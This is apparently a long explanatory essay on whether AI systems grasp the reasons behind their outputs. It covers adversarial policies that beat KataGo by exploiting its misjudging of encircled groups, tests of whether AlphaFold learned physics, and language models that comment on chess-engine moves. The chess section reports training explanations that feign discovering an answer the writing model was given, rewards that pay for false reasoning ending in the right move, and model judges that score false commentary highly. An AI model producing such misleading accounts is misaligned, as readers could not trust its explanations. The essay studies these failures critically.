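The chess network failed some hard puzzles because it tended to choose safe moves. In Go, researchers found a weakness that makes superhuman programs lose whole games to opponents an amateur can beat. The weakness is in judging whether the other side can capture a group of stones, a skill every beginner learns.

### What keeps a group alive

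Stones in Go don't move once they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes all its stones off the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can safely fill an eye only if that move takes the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is therefore alive, meaning permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both in one turn. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it before they capture it. Both players then count liberties, and the side with more usually wins the race.

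### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers gave it stronger versions, and then versions that searched more.

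The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while stray enemy stones still cancelled some of its territory under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers blocked such early passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program.

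This adversary places a small group inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo's value output puts its chance of winning above 99%, and often that figure falls sharply only one move before the capture.

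The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a level that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

People can win this way too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. When the leading professional Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one in 2026, apparently without this trick, it was Shin who received two free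 stones.

Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should never beat either program.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, which decided whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, a few channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, differed sharply. A later KataGo network, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in the same channels. This suggests where to look for the error, but the researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether the evaluation changed, so they can't say that these channels cause it.

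David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a cause in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where he writes as lightvector. The network may judge a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network could count a ring's six liberties three times and get 18. Wu thinks a method like this works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training does little to produce a better one.

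In a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports editing many of the misjudged positions and finding that breaking the ring removed the error, even when the group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but weaker evidence for the double-counting explanation, since some other faulty method might also fail only on rings. Wu was more than 70% confident of the general account, in which the network passes information mainly between neighbouring points and encounters too few rings in training to learn a harder method.

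### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair, along with two other defenses. For the first defense, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a transformer, which lets distant points on the board exchange information directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

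| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings. Training them took between 9% and 26% of the computation used to train their targets, except for the transformer program, whose training run was much shorter than KataGo's. The nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, because the original network won 66% of games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

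The transformer result counts against part of Wu's account. If the weakness came from passing information only between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction should have avoided it. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This fits the other part of Wu's account, that rings were too rare in training.

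They also found the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research non-profit FAR.AI, that the mistake is only two or three moves deep. The developer also found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but the network doesn't use that information here.

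The problem was still open in March 2026. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make networks truly reliable on them. Rings vary in size, liberties, eyes and the groups they are racing against, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. According to KataGo's training log, the project switched to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The ratings in the log come only from games between KataGo networks, so they wouldn't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

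### The argument from failure

Many people take these defeats as proof that KataGo never understood Go. The argument runs:

1. A player who understood what keeps a group alive would see that a ring is about to die, at least in positions that an amateur reads easily.
2. KataGo repeatedly fails to see this, even with enough search to beat every human at ordinary Go.
3. Therefore KataGo doesn't understand what keeps a group alive, and its skill rests on something narrower.

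The last line claims too much if it means that KataGo understands nothing. In many new positions, its choices depend on liberties and eyes, as they should. But it judges a ring of stones differently from a straight line, even though the same rule for capture applies to both. It has learned something that agrees with the rule for groups of ordinary shape, and it seems fair to call that a partial grasp of the reason.

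Human experts have blind spots too. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he didn't know what checkmate was. Wu says that people also misjudge some ring-shaped groups at first. But they usually learn the idea after a few examples and can then apply it to rings of other sizes. KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the ring or the group inside it took a slightly different form. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a person, and that an amateur could choose the right defence almost every time.

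The comparison with human experts isn't entirely fair to KataGo, because nobody can practise against a frozen copy of a grandmaster and query it millions of times. Such an attack might well reveal strange weaknesses in people too. But a grandmaster's weakness would match KataGo's only if it were obvious to amateurs and survived long training aimed at removing it.

More search helped KataGo but did not fix the problem. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, with 50 games played at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Search also relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it probably repeats the network's error until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture itself.

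More training might eventually succeed, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks could produce a fully robust program. The argument applies only to the networks people have tested. If a future network handled every known ring, researchers would need to test it on new kinds of ring to find out whether it had learned the rule or a long list of cases.

The flaw rarely matters in ordinary play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, with a notable case in top professional play only every few years. Someone reviewing a club game with KataGo can mostly ignore the problem. But an opponent who knows about it can build a ring in game after game, so the rate in past games is a poor guide to the risk. The rarity mainly explains how a faulty method could persist through so much training, and it doesn't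 make that method any closer to the rule.

### A false explanation that the engine would confirm

Suppose a commentary program had put KataGo's evaluation into words a few moves before the capture: "The ring is safe because it has plenty of liberties." This explanation would have matched KataGo's estimate, but it would have been false. If Wu is right about the double counting, it would also have been faithful, because an inflated count of liberties produced the evaluation. Similarly, the pawn made the chess network less confident in a checkmate but did not justify the lower confidence.

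A listener who checked the explanation with KataGo would have got the same mistake again. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly lost. A second engine might not help either, since ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings in Wu's test positions. When engines learn in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This also applies to KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo's move 37, although a large ring was hardly relevant with 36 stones on the board.

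Any amateur could have exposed the error by counting the ring's liberties by hand. This check works because the explanation makes a definite claim about the board. A remark that the ring gives its owner "influence" over the centre would have been much harder to refute. A faithful account of the counting method, if anyone had had one, would have been even more useful, because a reader could have worked out that the method would fail on rings before anyone trained an adversary to build them.

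## AlphaFold and the question of whether it learned physics

Nobody can check a predicted protein shape just by looking at it, whereas an amateur can expose a Go program's mistake by counting liberties. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds, and biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what the protein does in the cell depends on that shape. Reading the order of the residues is easy, but finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, against billions of known sequences. Even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17% of the residues, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*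 (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

### From related sequences to a shape

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that Jumper and colleagues describe, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Much of its information comes from the protein's evolutionary relatives. The program searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up so that each column shows the amino acids found at one position.

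Suppose that positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and that a positive charge on one attracts a negative charge on the other. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 weakens the contact, so organisms with a matching change at 80 tend to do better. Over millions of years, the two positions change together. A program can detect this pattern and use it as a clue that they are close in space.

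AlphaFold 2 stores a list of numbers for every pair of residues, called the pair representation, and refines it through 48 blocks of layers. Some updates work on triangles of residues, because the three distances must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A later part of the network gives each residue a position and an orientation. All residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the network moves them into place in steps. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back through the whole network several times.

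The developers trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, and penalised differences between predicted and true atom positions. They built in a good deal of geometry but little chemistry. For instance, nothing in the design rewards hydrogen bonds, which hold many folds together, yet the predicted structures contain them.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction held every two years, which uses structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 relies on comparing related sequences, and its accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 of them.

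AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on evolutionary data and produces atom positions by diffusion, starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position without being given their binding sites, compared with a previous best of 38%.

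Other groups have since built similar systems, including two open ones, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, that Masters and colleagues describe as comparably accurate. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, June 2026) still calls AlphaFold 3 the de facto standard. AI models now predict one stable shape very well for most natural proteins, but they don't predict how a protein changes shape nearly as well. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that they missed important changes of this kind in the latest CASP round it discusses.

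### A structure and a confidence score, but no reason

AlphaFold gives biologists a protein's predicted structure and an indication of which parts to trust. It doesn't explain why the protein folds that way, which a biologist could also want to know.

AlphaFold's confidence score is an estimate of a standard measure called lDDT. For each residue, lDDT measures how many of the distances to nearby atoms in the predicted structure match those in the experimental structure within set tolerances, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimental structure is available during training, so the developers could calculate the real score and train a small extra network to predict it from the final activations. For a protein with no experimental structure, that network outputs a predicted score, the pLDDT.

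Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 protein chains that laboratories had published after the training data ended. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a chain with a predicted score of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that the prediction accounted for 58% of the variation between chains. The score is therefore well calibrated on average, but it can be quite wrong for a particular protein. Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025), in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning*, note that badly modelled regions sometimes get high confidence.

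Feldman and colleagues are more critical. They generated five candidate structures for each of 100 proteins and checked whether the program ranked the most accurate one first. AlphaFold 3 did this about 25% of the time and AlphaFold 2 at most 35%, compared with 20% for picking at random. The five candidates were usually almost the same, though, so a wrong choice lowered the TM-score, a 0-to-1 measure of how well two whole structures match, by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average and by 0.17 at worst.

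They also found that AlphaFold 3 gave higher confidence scores to single-chain proteins when its training data included a similar structure (a correlation of 0.39). They take this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity. It may, but predictions are probably also more accurate for familiar structures, and a good confidence score should be higher when predictions are more accurate.

Like the value output of a chess engine, the confidence score indicates how far to trust an answer but gives no reason for it. A biochemist might explain a structure by pointing out that oily residues gather in the core, away from water, or that opposite charges hold two strands together. Such an explanation also helps predict the effect of changing one of those residues. The closest AlphaFold 2 comes to an explanation is a series of 192 intermediate structures, which Jumper and colleagues extracted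 by attaching a separate output to each block. The network reached one protein's final shape within a few layers, but rearranged another, from the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, many times. These structures show how the network's estimate improved, but they aren't evidence of the route that a real chain takes as it folds.

### The argument for a learned energy function

A protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the one in which the forces between its atoms and the surrounding water are best balanced. In principle, a program could predict this shape from the sequence alone if it had an accurate formula for the energy and a way to search for the minimum. Both are very hard to develop, partly because the number of possible shapes is enormous.

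*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) argues that AlphaFold has learned such a formula and needs the related sequences only to find the right region to search. If so, AlphaFold should be able to recognise a good structure without those sequences, even when it can't find such a structure itself.

To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence with no relatives, together with a "decoy", a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. AlphaFold 2 accepts known structures as hints, so they supplied the decoy as a hint, after blanking out its sequence and removing most of the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. They then scored each decoy as

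score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output),

where pTM is the network's own estimate of its overall accuracy, and the last factor is the TM-score between the decoy and the structure that AlphaFold produced.

The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for a specialised neural network and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy formula in Rosetta, a long-established program. Without a decoy or relatives, AlphaFold predicted these proteins poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.408. It could therefore judge structures that it was unable to find on its own.

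Many of the 133 proteins may have been in the training data, but the method also beat all the competing methods on decoys from the 2020 CASP round, which took place after the training data's cutoff. The results are good evidence that the network can tell whether a sequence suits a shape, but weaker evidence that it learned physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that takes its best value near the true structure, and say they don't mean literal thermodynamic energy. A network could learn such a function from which sequences go with which shapes in the archive, without representing the forces responsible.

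### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two very different folds, which makes them a harder test. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one end of the chain normally coils into helices held against the rest of the protein. When RfaH binds to certain other molecules, the same segment refolds into a sheet of side-by-side strands. A program that had learned the energies should favour both shapes over the many that never occur.

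In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures for 92 proteins that switch between two shapes, using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to produce more varied predictions. They obtained both shapes for 32 of the 92, even though most of these proteins' structures were probably in the training data. They succeeded with one of seven further proteins whose structures were not in the training data.

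Selecting predictions by confidence score made the results worse. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, but among the highest-ranked predictions the figure was nearly 70%. When Chakravarty and colleagues applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to pairs of real folds, it identified the lower-energy fold 50% of the time, no better than chance.

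This last result is consistent with the earlier one. Both folds of a switching protein are stable enough to exist, and the energy difference between them may be small, so a learned energy function could separate good decoys from bad ones and still be too crude to choose between two real folds. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) similarly finds evidence of a learned energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near the stable shapes.

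The RfaH segment provides more direct evidence of memory. When AlphaFold 2 processed the whole protein, its first pass predicted a sheet, in line with the evolutionary evidence, and later passes turned the segment into helices. A learned energy function could also explain this result, because the segment is normally helical in the whole protein. But Chakravarty and colleagues then gave AlphaFold the segment by itself, with no related sequences and a single pass. All 25 predictions were helical, whereas in the laboratory the isolated segment forms a sheet, because the rest of the protein is not there to hold the helices in place.

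Other researchers disagree about how much of the success memory explains. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues had proposed running AlphaFold on small clusters of similar sequences, each of which might contain evidence for a different fold. They later reported that 12 of 345 clusters gave the correct fold for RfaH or another switching protein, Mad2, at least half the time. Scrambling the columns of the aligned sequences, which should destroy the evidence about positions that evolve together, made the correct fold appear less often. They concluded that AlphaFold was using that evidence.

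Lee and Porter reply that the important question is whether AlphaFold could have predicted the second fold without training on it. They used CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that two other researchers had retrained without proteins' alternative shapes. CFold produced 1,200 structures from the 12 clusters, and none matched experiment. This is a strong reply for the fold-switching proteins, though retraining may also have weakened the network in other ways.

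CFold's other results show that the AlphaFold design does more than store structures. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative shapes it had never seen, mostly small or moderate changes. From full sets of related sequences, it also correctly predicted RfaH's sheet form and one of Mad2's two folds. Memory seems to matter most when a protein's second fold is very different from its first.

### Binding sites that can no longer bind

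Masters and colleagues tested whether predictions change when the physical reason for them disappears. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in the binding site help hold it. The researchers changed all eleven residues whose side chains touch it and ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on each version. They also ran physical simulations of how often ATP would stay bound.

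| Residues in the binding site | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | In the site, close to its true position |
| All glycine, the smallest | 42% | Almost the same position |
| All phenylalanine, large and oily | 0% | Still in the site or shifted only partly out of it |
| Unlike the originals in size and polarity | 0% | Still in the original site |

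Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The pattern also appeared in a second protein that wasn't in the training data. When the researchers made the same kinds of changes to 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the original position in more than half of the cases it had got right before.

Not all of these predictions were mistakes. The simulations suggest that ATP would still bind fairly often to the all-glycine site, because ATP also touches the protein's backbone. The researchers also added methyl groups to a sugar to weaken its binding. They credit Chai-1 with responding correctly because it moved the sugar out after the first addition, but in their own simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that stage. The cases in which the simulations showed no binding are much more convincing.

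Feldman and colleagues made even larger changes, altering up to 70% of the residues in 200 proteins and choosing replacements that should do as much damage as possible. With 40% of residues altered, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of a set of related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer alterations.

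AlphaFold 3 behaved no differently on proteins with close relatives in its training data than on proteins without them. This counts against the simplest version of the memory argument, in which the network looks up a known protein with a similar sequence. The network could still be matching the protein to a familiar shape.

The related sequences may explain much of why AlphaFold keeps predicting the original structure. Masters and colleagues point out that when someone alters a few residues, a database search will probably return the same relatives as before, and these still indicate the old structure. The training objective matters too. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which contains very few proteins with ruined structures. A chain that would never fold has no entry there, so the network has had little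 opportunity to learn what happens to such a chain.

By the standard applied to the chess networks, current protein models often, but not always, fail to capture the reasons for binding. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with up to three positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the binding site.

### What the networks compute

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) also looked for chemistry inside ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin (two strands joined by a tight turn) into one that normally forms helices. Copying activations for single residues worked best in early blocks, while copying those for pairs of residues worked in later blocks and, in Boltz-1, through most of the network.

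They then found a direction in the activations that separates positively from negatively charged residues. Without altering the sequence, they used it to push two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, and in all three models some of the helices became hairpins. Pushing the two strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects. A similar direction for oiliness also worked as chemistry would suggest. When they used it to make the oily side of a helix less oily, that side turned outwards.

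This is the best evidence so far that protein models use some chemistry, since like charges repel and opposite charges attract in their predictions, as they do in nature. But Boltz-1 is also one of the models that still placed ATP in a ruined binding site. This may be because the new charges do affect the network's prediction, but less than the evidence from related proteins, whose sequences are unchanged. Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly and by large amounts, so their results don't show how much charge matters in an ordinary prediction.

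They also transplanted activations between models, with partial success, after a simple mathematical conversion. They conclude that the models have converged on a shared way of turning chemistry into geometry. But the models learned from largely the same archive, so they could also share its biases.

Sparse features, which researchers used to label parts of a chess network, have given mixed results in protein models. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, had a language model name 8,567 features in ESMFold and traced how earlier ones influence later ones. They report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links, but some of the support is thin. For example, they accept one link because acidic residues tend to be on the surface and "exposed residues tend to pair", which could justify a great many links. Removing an earlier feature changed the later one 1.42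 times as much as a matched control edit did, so the control alone produced about 70% of the effect.

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examined Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds. One feature matched the active sites of protein-cutting enzymes almost perfectly, and another matched disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a chain. Together, 291 features accounted for about half the variation in Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. Most of the ten most influential features respond to the small molecule, and the researchers couldn't name them because few labelled examples exist. A drug designer would probably want to understand those features most.

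Biologists could already use some of this work to form hypotheses. Liu and colleagues' features in ESMFold marked likely disulfide bonds in 201 proteins without such labels. Of the 1,121 residues flagged, 594 had a suitable partner nearby in the predicted structure. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to make a predicted structure more exposed to water without changing its sequence, and *FoldSAE* (2025) applies the idea to RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest altering charge inside a model to study proteins that change shape with acidity, such as one on the surface of the influenza virus. They would still need to compare the results with measured structures, because their edits sometimes produced broken chains or overlapping atoms.

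### Experiment as the referee

In chess, a researcher can remove a pawn and work out from the rules whether a checkmate still works, but there is no comparable check for proteins. Physicists know the underlying laws, but calculating a fold from them is too slow for most proteins, and the usual shortcuts are inaccurate. Nobody has made Feldman and colleagues' altered proteins in a laboratory, so although many would almost certainly fail to fold, the exact number of wrong predictions is unknown. The simulations that Masters and colleagues used are also approximations. They had ATP bound to the normal site only 61% of the time, although a crystal structure shows it there.

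Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements, which don't depend on what a network learned. Chess engines at the highest level have no such check, and in Go, a second program often repeated KataGo's mistake. The laboratory check isn't always fully independent, because researchers sometimes use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their data, but the data can still show that a prediction is wrong.

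A biologist who wants to know whether a mutation destroys a binding site therefore shouldn't rely on AlphaFold 3's structure or confidence score alone. Feldman and colleagues recommend comparing its prediction with that of ESMFold, which is less accurate overall but more sensitive to mutations. Masters and colleagues recommend adding a physical simulation. If the decision is important enough, the biologist can make the mutated protein and measure whether it binds.

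## Language models that explain an engine's moves

A chess player who doubts an engine's move usually wants a reason, but engines can't give reasons in words. Language models can write a fluent paragraph about any move, but they often get the position wrong. Developers therefore use the engine to find or check the move and the language model to explain it.

The language model may find something that makes the move good without knowing what caused the engine to choose it, like the people who commented on AlphaGo's move 37. Its explanation can then be correct about the move but not about why the engine chose it.

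### Three ways to combine them

The simplest method is to give the language model the engine's analysis as text. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the engine's evaluation and a list of relevant concepts. To choose the concepts, they trained simple classifiers, much like the probes used on AlphaZero, to detect features such as king safety from Leela's activations. They then ranked the concepts by how much the move changed their scores.

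Five club players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o by itself scored 0.36 for correctness, compared with 0.43 when given the engine's evaluation and 0.60 when given the concepts as well. Comments people had posted on a chess forum scored 0.62. With the engine's help, the rate of references to illegal moves or non-existent pieces fell from 46% to 20%, but the rate of mistakes about long-term advantages stayed at 28%. A concept that changes when a move is played isn't necessarily the reason the engine chose that move. Maia-2, for instance, represented attacks on its pieces, but they didn't affect which moves it chose.

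A developer can also train the language model on explanations built around the engine's solution. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, had Stockfish solve about 40,000 puzzles. They gave each principal variation to a larger language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and told it to explain the solution as if discovering it, without revealing that it had seen the answer. They trained a small model, C1, on these explanations, then had it practise on new puzzles with a reward for each correct move. C1's accuracy on 900 test puzzles rose from almost zero to 48.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8% without the answers.

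The training explanations are unfaithful by design, since they describe a discovery that never took place. They may still help C1, which writes its reasoning before its move and can use that reasoning to choose. In a smaller trial, accuracy fell from about 20% to 16.3% when the explanations were written without pretending to discover the answer. But practice with rewards lowered C1's accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 26% to 22%, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the explanations of hard puzzles don't capture the real logic. The reward also depends only on the move, so C1 gets the full reward for a false explanation that ends in the right move.

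### Verbalization debt

The third method connects the language model directly to the engine's activations. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LLAMIA, which combines Leela with a language model of 14 billion weights. When the language model consults Leela about a position, a small network converts 1,024 activations from Leela's second-last layer into 32 items in the format the language model uses for words. The language model can also try a move and consult Leela again about the new position.

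They trained a second version of LLAMIA in the same way but gave it only text, typically a list of Leela's top moves with their probabilities and evaluations. LLAMIA itself received this text too. They define the "verbalization debt" as the difference in performance between the two systems, which is the performance lost by conveying the engine's knowledge only in words.

LLAMIA's advantage over its twin varied greatly between tasks. LLAMIA predicted human players' moves 53% of the time, and its twin 45%. A language model acting as judge scored LLAMIA's game commentary at 0.75 and the twin's at 0.40. When the two ranked puzzles by how interesting people find them, LLAMIA's rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings, and the twin's 0.08. Using a larger language model didn't remove the difference. When the researchers filled the 32 places with a plain encoding of the board instead,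 the commentary score fell to 0.29, so LLAMIA's advantage came from what Leela had computed, not from the extra space.

The debt in Harini and colleagues' experiment measures how much one short summary leaves out, since the twin's text omitted most of what Leela produces. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that putting an engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck. A longer text could list the probability of every legal move or include the concept scores that Kim and colleagues used, and it might leave out less.

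Human readers can't take in activations, so LLAMIA still has to put what it learns from Leela into English. The commentary seems to keep some of the benefit of the activations. Twelve players rated 1700 or higher preferred LLAMIA's commentary to its twin's in 72.2% of 180 judgements, and rated it 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy. Access to the activations makes a faithful explanation possible, but the training rewarded commentary that scored well, whether or not it identified the cause of Leela's move.

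### Checking commentary claim by claim

Most statements about a chess position are easy for a program to check. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACT-Eval, which splits a commentary into claims and the claims into parts. A language model, GPT-5.4, checks each part with tools that list legal moves, find the squares a piece attacks or get an evaluation from Stockfish. One example is the claim that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The queen does reach the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn blocks the file.

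The researchers asked six language models to explain moves in 325 positions to an intermediate player. For 125 of the positions, they also extracted the main ideas from expert commentary to measure how many each model mentioned. Four of the models wrote a second set of explanations with access to the chess tools.

| Model | False parts, no tools | False parts, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
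|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools made every model more accurate, but even the best one missed about two fifths of the experts' ideas. With tools, just 59.4% of GPT-5.4's claims met a stricter standard, which required the checker to verify every part of a claim.

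Without tools, the models were very poor at recognising bad moves. Of 265 moves, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only 5 of those were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. This shows that it can report an engine's evaluation, but Hebbar and colleagues don't take it as evidence that the model became better at judging chess.

Two commentaries on the same move show how an explanation can be correct but leave out why the move works. Black's queen gives check on h4, forcing White's king to g1. Black's rook then captures on g2 with check, which opens a diagonal for the queen to take White's queen on e7. One commentary explained this sequence. The other praised the queen's new square and the attack on the exposed king. Its individual claims were defensible and its verdict on the move was right, but it never mentioned the rook capture, so a reader would not learn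 how Black wins.

The error rates are probably too low. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the claims and agreed with 83% to 94% of the checker's "incorrect" verdicts, depending on the player, but with only 14% to 57% of its "correct" ones. Some of that disagreement is minor, because the researchers counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect. The coverage figures are probably also too low, because the checker was stricter than people about whether a commentary had mentioned an idea.

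Researchers often save time by having a language model grade explanations, but ACT-Eval shows that the model can give high scores to false ones. Hebbar and colleagues tested GCC-Eval, a model judge that Kim and colleagues had built for chess commentary and supplied with engine analysis. It gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent commentary in which two of the three factual claims were false and none of the experts' ideas appeared. Among 264 commentaries in which at least half the checked parts were false, 39.8% scored 4 or more for relevance and 25.0% scored 4 or more for completeness. Kim and colleagues had left the grading of correctness to people, but a commentary that is mostly false can hardly be a complete explanation of a move.

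### How well a reader plays afterwards

An explanation of a chess move can be accurate and still be useless to a player. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) therefore measure an explanation by how well someone plays after reading it. They call the task of writing these explanations strategy verbalization. Stockfish first finds the best move in a puzzle, the opponent's three best replies, and the best answer to each, continuing to the end of the puzzle. A language model then describes this tree of moves in a short paragraph.

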